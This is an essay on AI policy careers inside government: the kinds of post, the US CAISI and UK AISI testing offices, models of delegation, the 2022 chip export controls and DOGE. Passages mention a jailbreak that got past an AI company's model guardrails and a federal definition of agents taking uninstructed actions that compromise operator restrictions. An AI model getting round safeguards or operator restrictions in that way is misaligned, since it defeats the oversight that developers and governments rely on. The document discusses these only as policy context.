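# Working inside government to influence AI policy: the case for long technical service and the risks of capture

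## What it means to work inside government on AI

A machine-learning researcher who worries about the dangers of advanced AI can work in a government agency, join a company that builds these systems, or campaign from outside through a think tank or advocacy group. The government option is fairly new for this kind of specialist. The United States and the United Kingdom both set up offices to test advanced models in 2023, so the record of people who have tried it is short.

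Much of the dispute concerns AI safety, meaning work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. This includes preventing a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, or a system from evading its operators' restrictions. It does not include issues such as higher electricity bills near a data centre, even when voters care about them.

*The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes a typical case for working in government. It argues that the US government may matter more than any other actor in how AI develops, that particular people in particular offices write its policy, and that when a crisis suddenly makes a new policy possible, the people who can act on it are those who already have expertise and contacts. It concludes that specialists should get in early. Critics raise three main objections.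 The first is that a job under one administration, or a known link to a movement, can tie both the specialist and AI safety itself to one political side, and the other side will hold it against them. (80,000 Hours concedes part of this, and warns readers that some jobs and donations can narrow a career to one party.) The second is that insiders lose independence, because they have to carry out policies they may think mistaken, and may come to see the problem as their employer, the industry or a funder sees it. The third is that people who take a public job mainly to influence AI policy may do the job itself badly, or mislead colleagues about why they are there.

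### The kinds of post

How much weight each objection deserves depends a good deal on the terms of the job, and those terms differ widely among government jobs. The table shows the usual American pattern, though individual posts vary.

| Post | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Usual length | Public speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career official | Agency managers, on merit | The agency | The agency, for cause, normally with a right of appeal | Open-ended, across governments | No partisan activity on duty; official statements need approval |
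| Political appointee | The president or an agency head; the Senate confirms the most senior | The agency or the White House | The president or agency head, at will | The administration's term at most, often less | Defends the administration's policy |
| Fixed-term technical hire | Agency managers, often by a faster route | The agency | The agency, most easily during a trial period | One to four years | As for a career official |
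| Placed fellow | An outside body proposes, the host office chooses | The outside body, the host, or both | The host can end the placement | One or two years | The host's rules, plus any the outside body sets |
| Legislative staffer | A member of Congress or a committee chair | Congress | The same member or chair, at will | While the member keeps the seat or the chair | By custom the member speaks and the staffer stays quiet |
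| Member of a reform unit | The unit's leaders, often close to the president | The agency or the White House | The unit's leaders or the agency head | Months to about four years | As for other executive staff, under closer political control |

Career officials and political appointees must both advance the administration's policies, whatever they think privately. The White House has about 2,000 staff, and 80,000 Hours puts the share of political appointees among them at roughly 10%. The rest are career civil servants. They do not have to belong to a party, and in principle they keep their jobs when power changes hands, though recent changes have weakened that protection for some posts.

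A researcher who arrives from a university also gives up a good deal of freedom to speak publicly. The Hatch Act of 1939 bars executive-branch employees from partisan campaigning on duty. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a case about a prosecutor's internal memo that questioned a search warrant, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. An official who writes as a private citizen on a matter of public concern keeps some protection, which courts weigh against the employer's interest in running the office. A CAISI scientist would therefore have a stronger First Amendment claim if punished for an opinion piece than for a blunt paragraph in an evaluation report, although someone with inside knowledge would generally want more protection for the report. The Hatch Act does not cover congressional staff, but a staffer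 who publicly contradicts the member risks being fired.

Britain also has both career officials and political appointees, but in different proportions. Permanent civil servants are hired through open competition and must serve whichever government is in office impartially. Ministers choose a small number of special advisers, who normally leave with them, whereas an incoming US president fills about 4,000 political posts. A British specialist is therefore much more likely to enter government as a civil servant than as a political appointee.

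Placed fellows are the hardest type to classify because another organisation may still employ them. In the executive branch, the usual legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofit organisations, and lend them its own. The agency, the home organisation and the employee sign an agreement that sets the duties and a negotiated split of the salary cost. The visitor either takes a temporary federal appointment or comes on detail, which means doing federal work while remaining an employee of the home organisation. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the visitor under either arrangement.

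The text of the Act gives little support to the claim, made by at least one newspaper, that it is also the basis for outside-paid fellows in Congress. Its definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a short list of legislative-branch bodies, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The list omits the House, the Senate, their committees and members' own offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is hard to describe as an agency. Fellows in Congress work under each chamber's own rules on ethics and outside pay. This matters for accountability because the Act's safeguards, including the written agreement, do not cover them.

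### One post in detail

CAISI, the US centre for testing advanced AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In 2026 NIST advertised for a Member of Technical Staff on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team. The person hired would build and run evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, including tests of how AI agents perform in areas relevant to national security. They would also track the pace of AI progress, run machine-learning experiments, and work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks. This is largely a research engineer's work, though the job also includes briefing officials.

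Applicants need a year of specialised experience at one of two levels of seniority, a degree cannot substitute for it, and NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé. NIST recruited under direct-hire authority, which it can use for occupations where it has a severe shortage of candidates. Under that authority, managers do not have to rate and rank applicants or apply the usual preference for veterans. Ordinary federal hiring can leave applicants waiting months for a reply, according to 80,000 Hours, so direct hiring helps people who have other offers. It has not solved the shortage of candidates everywhere. The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists that started in December 2025, had brought in ten people by the following June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

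The terms of tenure are less attractive. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition, but it may also impose a one-year trial period. At the end of that year, the job ends unless a superior certifies in writing that keeping the employee "advances the public interest". Factors in the decision include performance and conduct, the needs of the agency, the efficiency of the federal service, and whether continued employment would advance the "organizational goals of the agency or the Government". An evaluator whose work nobody faulted could therefore lose the job because the government's goals had changed, though this is not evidence that managers use the power that way.

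Staff must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that, which matters for anyone who comes from an AI company and still owns shares in it.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers, so readers will find the new terms in US documents from late 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed the text, which includes the odd commitment that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. Statutes keep their wording, and agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

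According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for now and gives officials 60 days to develop a possible new one. A federal memo on "SI" may therefore concern software as ordinary as a spam filter, whereas researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities.

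The new wording spread quickly. On 23 October the Marine Corps instructed its personnel to adopt it, and on 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with its programmes unchanged, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. The order does not apply to Congress, where House members from both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. The episode is minor, but it illustrates how little control officials have over their own words.

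### The American bodies

CAISI has had three names in three years. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists its formal tasks under that name. The centre makes voluntary testing agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents US interests abroad against regulation that the department considers burdensome. By mid-October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

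That list of tasks only partly fits AI safety. The department directed attention to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and did not include loss of human control among its examples. 80,000 Hours nonetheless describes the centre as developing tests for loss-of-control scenarios. The two accounts are compatible because the department's list is not exhaustive, but a specialist who joined mainly to study loss of control would depend on a manager reading the mandate to include it.

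A technical employee who was at the centre from April to July 2026 would have worked under three heads. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press) reports that the department hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Both left in far less time than a one-year trial period. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since Fall's resignation. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year.

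The lines of authority above the centre have shifted too. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science and technology and coordinates agencies' work on them. In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press about an informal arrangement for CAISSI staff to report to a White House office. Trump fired Cairncross later that month. News' *Trump names intelligence chief as acting national cyber director after tech outages* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will fill in until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies.

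Trump had already put Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

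The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at the same meeting the Force commissioned a risk report from the president's outside council of science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which could include loss of control. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times), drawing on press accounts of the charter, adds that the Force will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

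For now, the Force is an advisory body. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody yet knew what authority the role carried or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models, MeriTalk reported. In early December, the Force's officials met AI companies about the voluntary safety accord they had signed in September. The companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report.

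Congress makes the laws and sets the budgets under which all these offices work, and its committees do most of the detailed work. Committees also investigate. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. The chairs will change in January 2027 because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Legislative staffers routinely face the risk that the person who hired them will lose the chair, and with it the jobs reserved for the majority's staff.

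### The British and European bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models and researches their risks within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its first chair. In 2025, both it and its American counterpart, CAISI, dropped "safety" from their names. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that UK AISI receives roughly $80 million a year.

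The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, and Lucilla Sioli became its first director in 2024. Its staff supervise providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. They have legal powers to demand information and, through the Commission, to impose fines. A specialist there helps enforce binding law, whereas CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary.

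## How an official's knowledge becomes influence

An official has influence over a decision if it would have come out differently, or at another time, without them. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in much this way in *The Concept of Power* (1957), as getting people to do what they would not otherwise have done. By this test, a scientist who briefs a cabinet secretary every week has no influence if the secretary has already decided, or if the next person on the shortlist would have given the same briefing. But when an agency struggles to fill a technical post, the post may be vacant without that scientist.

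Access, rank and visibility can be misleading signs of influence, but they are easier to see than influence, and people often rely on them. Access is the chance to put a case to whoever decides, rank is formal authority, and visibility is public prominence, such as standing next to the president at a press conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that he was Amazon's point of contact when the company had a safety concern about new models from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. An analyst unknown to journalists, meanwhile, may choose a number in a regulation that determines which products a company can sell.

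Influence can also leave no trace, as when a minister drops a plan because she expects the department's engineers to find the flaw in it. The best proof of influence would be a record of what the decision-maker intended before the official spoke, but governments seldom release one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office withheld key documents about its voluntary scheme for testing AI models, despite a September 2026 agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information. Claims about who influenced recent American AI policy therefore rely heavily on unnamed officials, who have reasons to exaggerate their own role or their allies'.

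### Four routes

Most instructions leave something open, and the person who carries them out has to settle it. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes teachers, police officers and welfare workers who had more cases than they could handle properly and rules too vague or too numerous to apply in full. They coped by inventing routines, such as ways to decide which cases deserved extra time. Lipsky argued that these routines, added together, were the policy the public actually received.

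AI evaluators have discretion of this kind. An agreement that lets CAISI test a model before release does not settle which dangerous tasks to include, how many hours to spend trying to get round the model's safeguards, or how much success should count as worrying. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack after an afternoon of testing may manage it after a week with better tools. However, a superior can overrule an evaluator more easily than one of Lipsky's police officers, because the officers handled thousands of small cases out of their supervisors' sight, whereas an evaluator handles a few large ones that companies and senior officials watch closely.

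CAISI also has some discretion over how other agencies buy AI. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, announced that CAISI had agreed to supply tools and methods for evaluating advanced models and to help choose and interpret benchmarks. The two bodies will also write checklists for other agencies. If a checklist omits a test, a procurement officer with no background in machine learning is unlikely to add it.

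80,000 Hours, in *AI policy in the US government*, argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. By implementation it means getting details right, working through disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up. Its main example of the gap between wanting regulation and getting useful regulation is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mostly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022, driven by illegally made fentanyl. This example gives the claim about implementation little support, because it mainly shows legislators aiming at a threat that then changed. Flawless execution of the same laws would still have missed much of the fentanyl problem. 80,000 Hours also generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, the most obvious way into implementation, because promotion to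 a senior one usually takes a long time.

Officials who know more than their superiors can also choose what to pass on. Max Weber, the German sociologist, wrote early in the twentieth century that a political master facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts, and that bureaucracies protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret. An AI evaluator can have some of this power without hiding anything, because a summary that opens with the one test in fifty that went badly will leave a different impression from one that opens with the average. But a superior can take over this power by deciding which findings may leave the office.

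Whoever writes the first draft decides much of what everyone else will argue about. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled an extreme case in 1978, in which the drafter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a legislator's ideal policy is 0 on some scale and existing policy stands at 3. She will accept anything closer to 0 than 3 is, so a drafter who prefers 2 can get 2, even though she would rather have 0. Real legislators can amend a draft, but they often lack the time or knowledge to change its technical definitions.

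A later reporting law could copy a definition that CAISSI helped write in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guidance containing it, in which CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's restrictions. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition excludes actions that an attacker induced by feeding the agent hidden instructions, because those count as instructed. With this definition, federal guidance addresses loss of human control, which is absent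 from the Commerce Department's examples of risks for the centre. Because three agencies worked on the text, it is hard to tell from outside how much of the wording came from CAISSI's staff.

An agency may also earn such a reputation for competence that politicians mostly leave it alone. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a study of US departments between 1862 and 1928, Daniel Carpenter argued that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won autonomy, meaning that politicians deferred to them even when they would have preferred something else, while the Interior Department did not. The successful departments had abilities no rival could match, and their middle-ranking chiefs stayed for years and built support in many unconnected places. Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, spent more than two decades testing food for adulteration and recruiting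 allies before Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906. The variety of allies was important to Carpenter's argument because a politician can dismiss an agency's admirers as interested parties if they are all firms it deals with.

### When it pays to delegate

Political scientists use a simple model to work out when a legislator should let an expert official decide. The right policy depends on a shock, meaning a fact that varies and that only the official can learn, such as how easily attackers can get past a new AI system's safeguards. The shock, *x*, averages zero and has variance s². The legislator wants policy to equal *x*, and her loss is the square of the gap between the two.

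If she decides without knowing *x*, her best choice is its average, zero, and her expected loss is the average of *x*², which is s². The official wants policy to equal *x* + b, where b measures how far his aim differs from hers. If she delegates, he learns *x* and chooses *x* + b. Policy is then always b away from what she wants, so her loss is b². She should therefore delegate only if |b| is less than s.

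Suppose the shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. The variance of this distribution is its width squared divided by 12, here 36/12, so s² is 3 and the limit on |b| is about 1.73. With an official whose b is 1, her loss is 1, much better than the 3 she expects when she decides without knowing the shock. With an official whose b is 2, her loss is 4, so she would do better to guess.

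More uncertainty makes her more tolerant. If the shock ranged from −6 to 6, s² would be 12 and she would accept an official whose aim differed from hers by up to about 3.46. This is encouraging for AI specialists with unusual views, because few subjects leave legislators as unsure of the facts.

Less encouragingly, she has to estimate b. Suppose the range is again −3 to 3, and she thinks an official is equally likely to have b = 0 or b = 2.5. Her expected loss from delegating is then half of 6.25, or 3.125. That is slightly more than the loss of 3 she expects if she decides alone, so she keeps the decision, even though there is a 50% chance that the official wants exactly what she wants. A specialist can therefore lose authority because they are wrongly suspected of having an agenda. The White House may have reasoned similarly when it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four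 days into his time as CAISI's director.

The legislator could also ask the official what he has learned and then decide for herself. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) why this can work badly. An official with b = 1 wants her to think the shock is higher than it is. She knows that, so she cannot trust an exact figure from him. In the example, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the shock is above or below −2. If he says below, she chooses −2.5, the middle of that range, and if he says above, she chooses 0.5. An official who sees a shock of exactly −2 wants a policy of −1, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to misreport which side he is on. Her expected loss is 1.75, compared with 3 if she ignores him and 1 if she lets him decide.

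CAISI only advises, so the result about asking is closer to its position. But the calculation assumes that nobody can check what the official says. A legislator has less need to trust an evaluator's motives if the evaluator publishes a test that outsiders can repeat. This is one reason a ban on publication can reduce a technical office's credibility as well as its publicity. The model also assumes that the official answers to one person. A CAISI scientist answers in different ways to a director, a commerce secretary, the White House and Congress, and b may be small for one of them and large for another.

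### Why officials learn anything

This section has so far taken the official's knowledge as given. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty ask why officials acquire it. Learning takes effort, civil service pay does not rise much with expertise, and in their model the expertise has little value to any other employer. They distinguish officials who do not care which policy the government adopts ("slackers") from officials who do ("zealots"). The legislature cannot reward expertise with money, but it can give discretion over policy to officials who have become experts. Slackers place no value on discretion, so they do not learn, while zealots will put in the work if they expect to be able to use what they learn.

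A simplified version fits the same example. Suppose learning the shock lowers the official's utility by 1. If he has discretion but decides without learning it, he misses his own target by a squared distance of 3 on average, and learning removes that loss. A zealot who counts policy losses in full gains 3 from learning, more than the 1 he loses, so he learns. If he cared a fifth as much, he would gain only 0.6 and would not learn, and a slacker would gain nothing. If the legislator ignores officials and always chooses zero, even the keenest zealot gains nothing, because his knowledge cannot change the policy. An official therefore has reason to learn only if he both cares about policy and has discretion.

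A legislature that wants expert officials has to accept that they will have aims of their own. Taking away their discretion would contain those aims, but it would also remove their reason to become experts. Gailmard and Patty describe the resulting bureaucracy as politicised, although their zealots care about policy and need not be loyal to a party. In this model, any expert agency will have officials with an agenda, which is what critics object to when AI specialists enter government.

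The assumption that expertise has little value outside government fits AI badly, because companies pay very well for machine-learning skill. Somebody indifferent to policy could develop that skill in a government job and then leave for a company. The assumption fits better for knowledge specific to government, such as classified threat reporting or how export licensing works in practice. Outside demand also means that officials who care strongly about policy can find work elsewhere if they lose discretion over it.

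### CAISI and UK AISI in 2026

The two testing offices are a good place to look for these effects because they do similar work and have a memorandum of understanding to share research and testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares them in detail. Transformer is a news publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that also finances many AI safety organisations, and the article's title makes its sympathies clear.

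Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, while the Associated Press gives $10 million, because Transformer includes a second source of money. The explanatory statement to the 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "up to $10,000,000" for NIST's work through CAISI. Transformer also counts $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The fund awarded the Commerce Department $10 million for the centre in July 2024 (GSA, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024), and Transformer spreads that award over two years. It calls the award a loan, while Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it a one-time grant in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.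 Either way the money runs out, so $10 million is the better guide to what CAISI can count on each year, as long as Congress renews it.

Transformer puts UK AISI's figure at "almost six times" CAISI's $15 million, or a little under $90 million. This is close to the total implied by the Associated Press' ratio.

UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reports that this is more than three times CAISI's staff, so CAISI would have about 30 people. They include Paul Christiano, who previously ran a team at OpenAI and joined as head of AI safety in 2024, when Axios described NIST as short of cash. Transformer also reports that observers widely rate CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington.

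In early May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with AI companies that allowed it to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting.

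President Trump signed that order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The following week, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the order. Internal testing continued. Some administration officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

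There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards helps attackers, and the NSA knows far more than CAISI about hostile states. But CAISI's published work also included comparisons of American and Chinese models and findings about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The administration's allies wanted that work to continue. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as far as possible and called NIST's experts a trusted resource for leading AI companies (Budd, 2026). OpenAI also lobbied to preserve the centre's powers. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research, although the October guidance on incidents shows that it could publish some kinds of document.

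Carpenter's account suggests one reason this support was not enough. CAISI had admirers in both parties and in industry, but it was less than three years old and had no large public constituency like the farmers who backed the Department of Agriculture. It also lacked admirers among the people closest to the president. The ban on publication then made it harder for CAISI to win more support. UK AISI has kept publishing, and The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

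The published record of vulnerabilities also favours the British. Transformer looked at the documents OpenAI issued with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic issued with Mythos and Fable, its strongest models at the time. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is good evidence that the companies took the British tests seriously enough to report them, but weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing. An office under orders not to publish might pass on its findings privately, and some of CAISI's work concerns matters that a company would not describe in public.

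CAISI had some part in the most dramatic American AI policy decision of the year. It began when Amazon told Bessent about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's guardrails. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's direction, told Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei to expect export controls so sweeping that the company would have to take Mythos and Fable offline. Transformer says CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and that its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. It concludes that CAISI was peripheral, and that the decision came out of a contest among Bessent, Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders.

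Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, which prompted further fixes before the models returned on 1 July.

The two accounts are compatible if we separate the decision to take the models down from the terms of their return. CAISI's tests probably had little to do with the decision to take them down. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other companies' leading models had the same weakness, and a decision based mainly on the technical finding would presumably have covered those models too. If the official's account is right, the evaluators did change the terms of the models' return, because Anthropic altered its safeguards more than it had intended. But one unnamed official is weak evidence, the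 NSA reached the same judgment, and Bessent and Wiles were meanwhile pressing the Commerce Department to reopen access. Any influence CAISI had came during implementation, roughly where 80,000 Hours would expect it.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 is thinner. The administration delayed the model and later approved it, and Transformer again describes CAISI's role as peripheral. Axios reports that OpenAI was in daily technical discussions while the release was on hold, but does not name the agencies involved.

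Neither office can order a company to do anything, but Transformer thinks UK AISI has more influence across its own government than CAISI has across its own. It notes that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These facts mostly show access rather than influence. The strongest evidence of the institute's influence is in the companies' testing, where it has given developers specific flaws to fix. CAISI had less evidence of this kind, but it worked for a government that was willing to take a model off the market, and it had a say in when the model came back.

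Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that evaluators who lose discretion will put less effort into learning, or leave. The Associated Press mentions departures from CAISI but does not give the reasons. Britain's lead in published findings could equally come from its office having over three times the staff. One year of evidence from two offices, one of them much richer, is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

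The October plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House would bring the centre closer still. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the centre, according to CNA's summary of reporting by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to White House decision-making on AI. The Associated Press found that some outside observers expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, while others feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

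The move would improve access, and it might reassure the White House that the evaluators share its aims. Under the delegation model, the White House should then trust them with more. The six months of co-management give limited grounds for optimism. CAISI helped set the terms for the return of Anthropic's models, if Axios' source is right, but it lost the freedom to publish. Staff who report to the White House will find it harder to show outsiders that nobody has edited their conclusions. Their access also depends on who holds the posts above them, and Trump dismissed Cairncross the following month.

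### The chip controls of October 2022

An earlier case is better evidence that insiders changed American AI policy. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. By then, several people who had studied the subject at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, had worked in the White House. Saif Khan, who had written papers at CSET in favour of controls on chipmaking equipment, joined the National Security Council staff. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, was the council's senior director for technology. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts on technology and national security from 2021 until he left in mid-2022 to run the research organisation RAND.

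The evidence for their influence is mostly circumstantial. They had argued for controls of this sort and took jobs in the offices that coordinated the policy, and the government then adopted it. No public record shows which parts any of them wrote. Some tightening was also likely without them. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and had pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines from China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended tighter controls on equipment. The insiders therefore most plausibly influenced the rule's timing and form. It covered a whole country and identified AI chips by their performance, whereas earlier measures had mostly named particular firms. Specialists disagree about whether the controls made advanced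 AI any safer.

The response of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, supports the claim that details matter. The rule caught chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing performance and another, set at 600 gigabytes per second, for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with that speed cut to 400. Because of the speed threshold, a single number in a technical annex, Chinese AI companies could legally buy the A800 for about a year, until the bureau removed that threshold in October 2023.

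The rule also let the Commerce Department grant licences, and under a later administration the department approved large sales to Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that by November 2026, members of Congress from both parties were pushing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

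## Joining an effort to reform agencies

The specialists behind the chip controls had studied the subject for years before they took jobs in established offices. In early 2025, some people who were worried about advanced AI proposed the much quicker route of influencing the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, as the US DOGE Service, and set up a temporary organisation inside it that would close on 4 July 2026. Elon Musk ran DOGE as an adviser to the president, and his staff worked inside agencies to cut jobs, contracts and spending.

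### The case for influencing DOGE

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. DOGE stood between the president's circle and the agencies, and the White House would give it the tasks that needed loyal people.
2. Orders from the top leave a great deal open, so DOGE's discretion would affect what agencies did, including whether offices that worked on AI survived the cuts.
3. DOGE's staff were few, young and technically trained. Outsiders could reach them cheaply, and they would probably take warnings about AI more seriously than most officials did.
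4. Senior people in the administration had not settled their views on advanced AI, and might pick them up from whoever was nearby.
5. Informing DOGE's staff, or joining them, was therefore a cheap way to influence AI policy.

Supporters of working with DOGE had doubts. It might not last, and it had enough enemies to harm any cause associated with it. Its leaders had picked staff partly for loyalty to Trump and Musk, so the staff might not argue with either man in a crisis. Its job was to cut spending, which left little room for other concerns. Joining DOGE also looked much riskier than talking to it, because its later conduct could ruin a member's credibility.

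One sceptic rejected this account entirely, arguing that DOGE existed to give the president a pretext for dismissing officials who got in his way. If an investigator lost her job along with a dozen other people, her dismissal would look like cost-cutting.

### How the premises held up

DOGE did have the position and freedom the argument depended on. Statecraft's *50 Thoughts on DOGE*, written in March 2025 with what its author called low to medium confidence, reported that DOGE staff often arrived at an agency with no instructions except to look around. Sources elsewhere in the administration knew no more than outsiders about what DOGE was doing on a given day.

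Its staff had less discretion than this suggests. Statecraft had heard that DOGE was steering them towards projects with measurable job cuts or dollar savings. An engineer who spent a month on the security of AI systems would have had neither to report.

The case most relevant to AI is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the 2022 chip rule. DOGE dismissed about 15 of its roughly 500 staff. According to Statecraft, at least a handful of them were among the people best placed to keep the most powerful AI technologies out of Chinese hands. They lost their jobs because they were probationary employees, who have recently been hired or promoted and can appeal against dismissal only on narrow grounds. Agencies had begun to recruit AI specialists in large numbers only in the previous two years, so cuts to probationary staff were especially likely to affect these specialists.

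This is also the best evidence that the argument was partly right. Agencies could exempt probationary employees they considered essential, so a DOGE engineer who understood export controls might have saved a few of those 15 jobs. That would have been worth doing, but it would matter much less than influencing how the United States handles advanced AI.

The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, survived staff cuts at NIST, its parent agency. Press reports in February 2025 suggested that NIST was about to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, including some at the institute, but it eventually dismissed far fewer.

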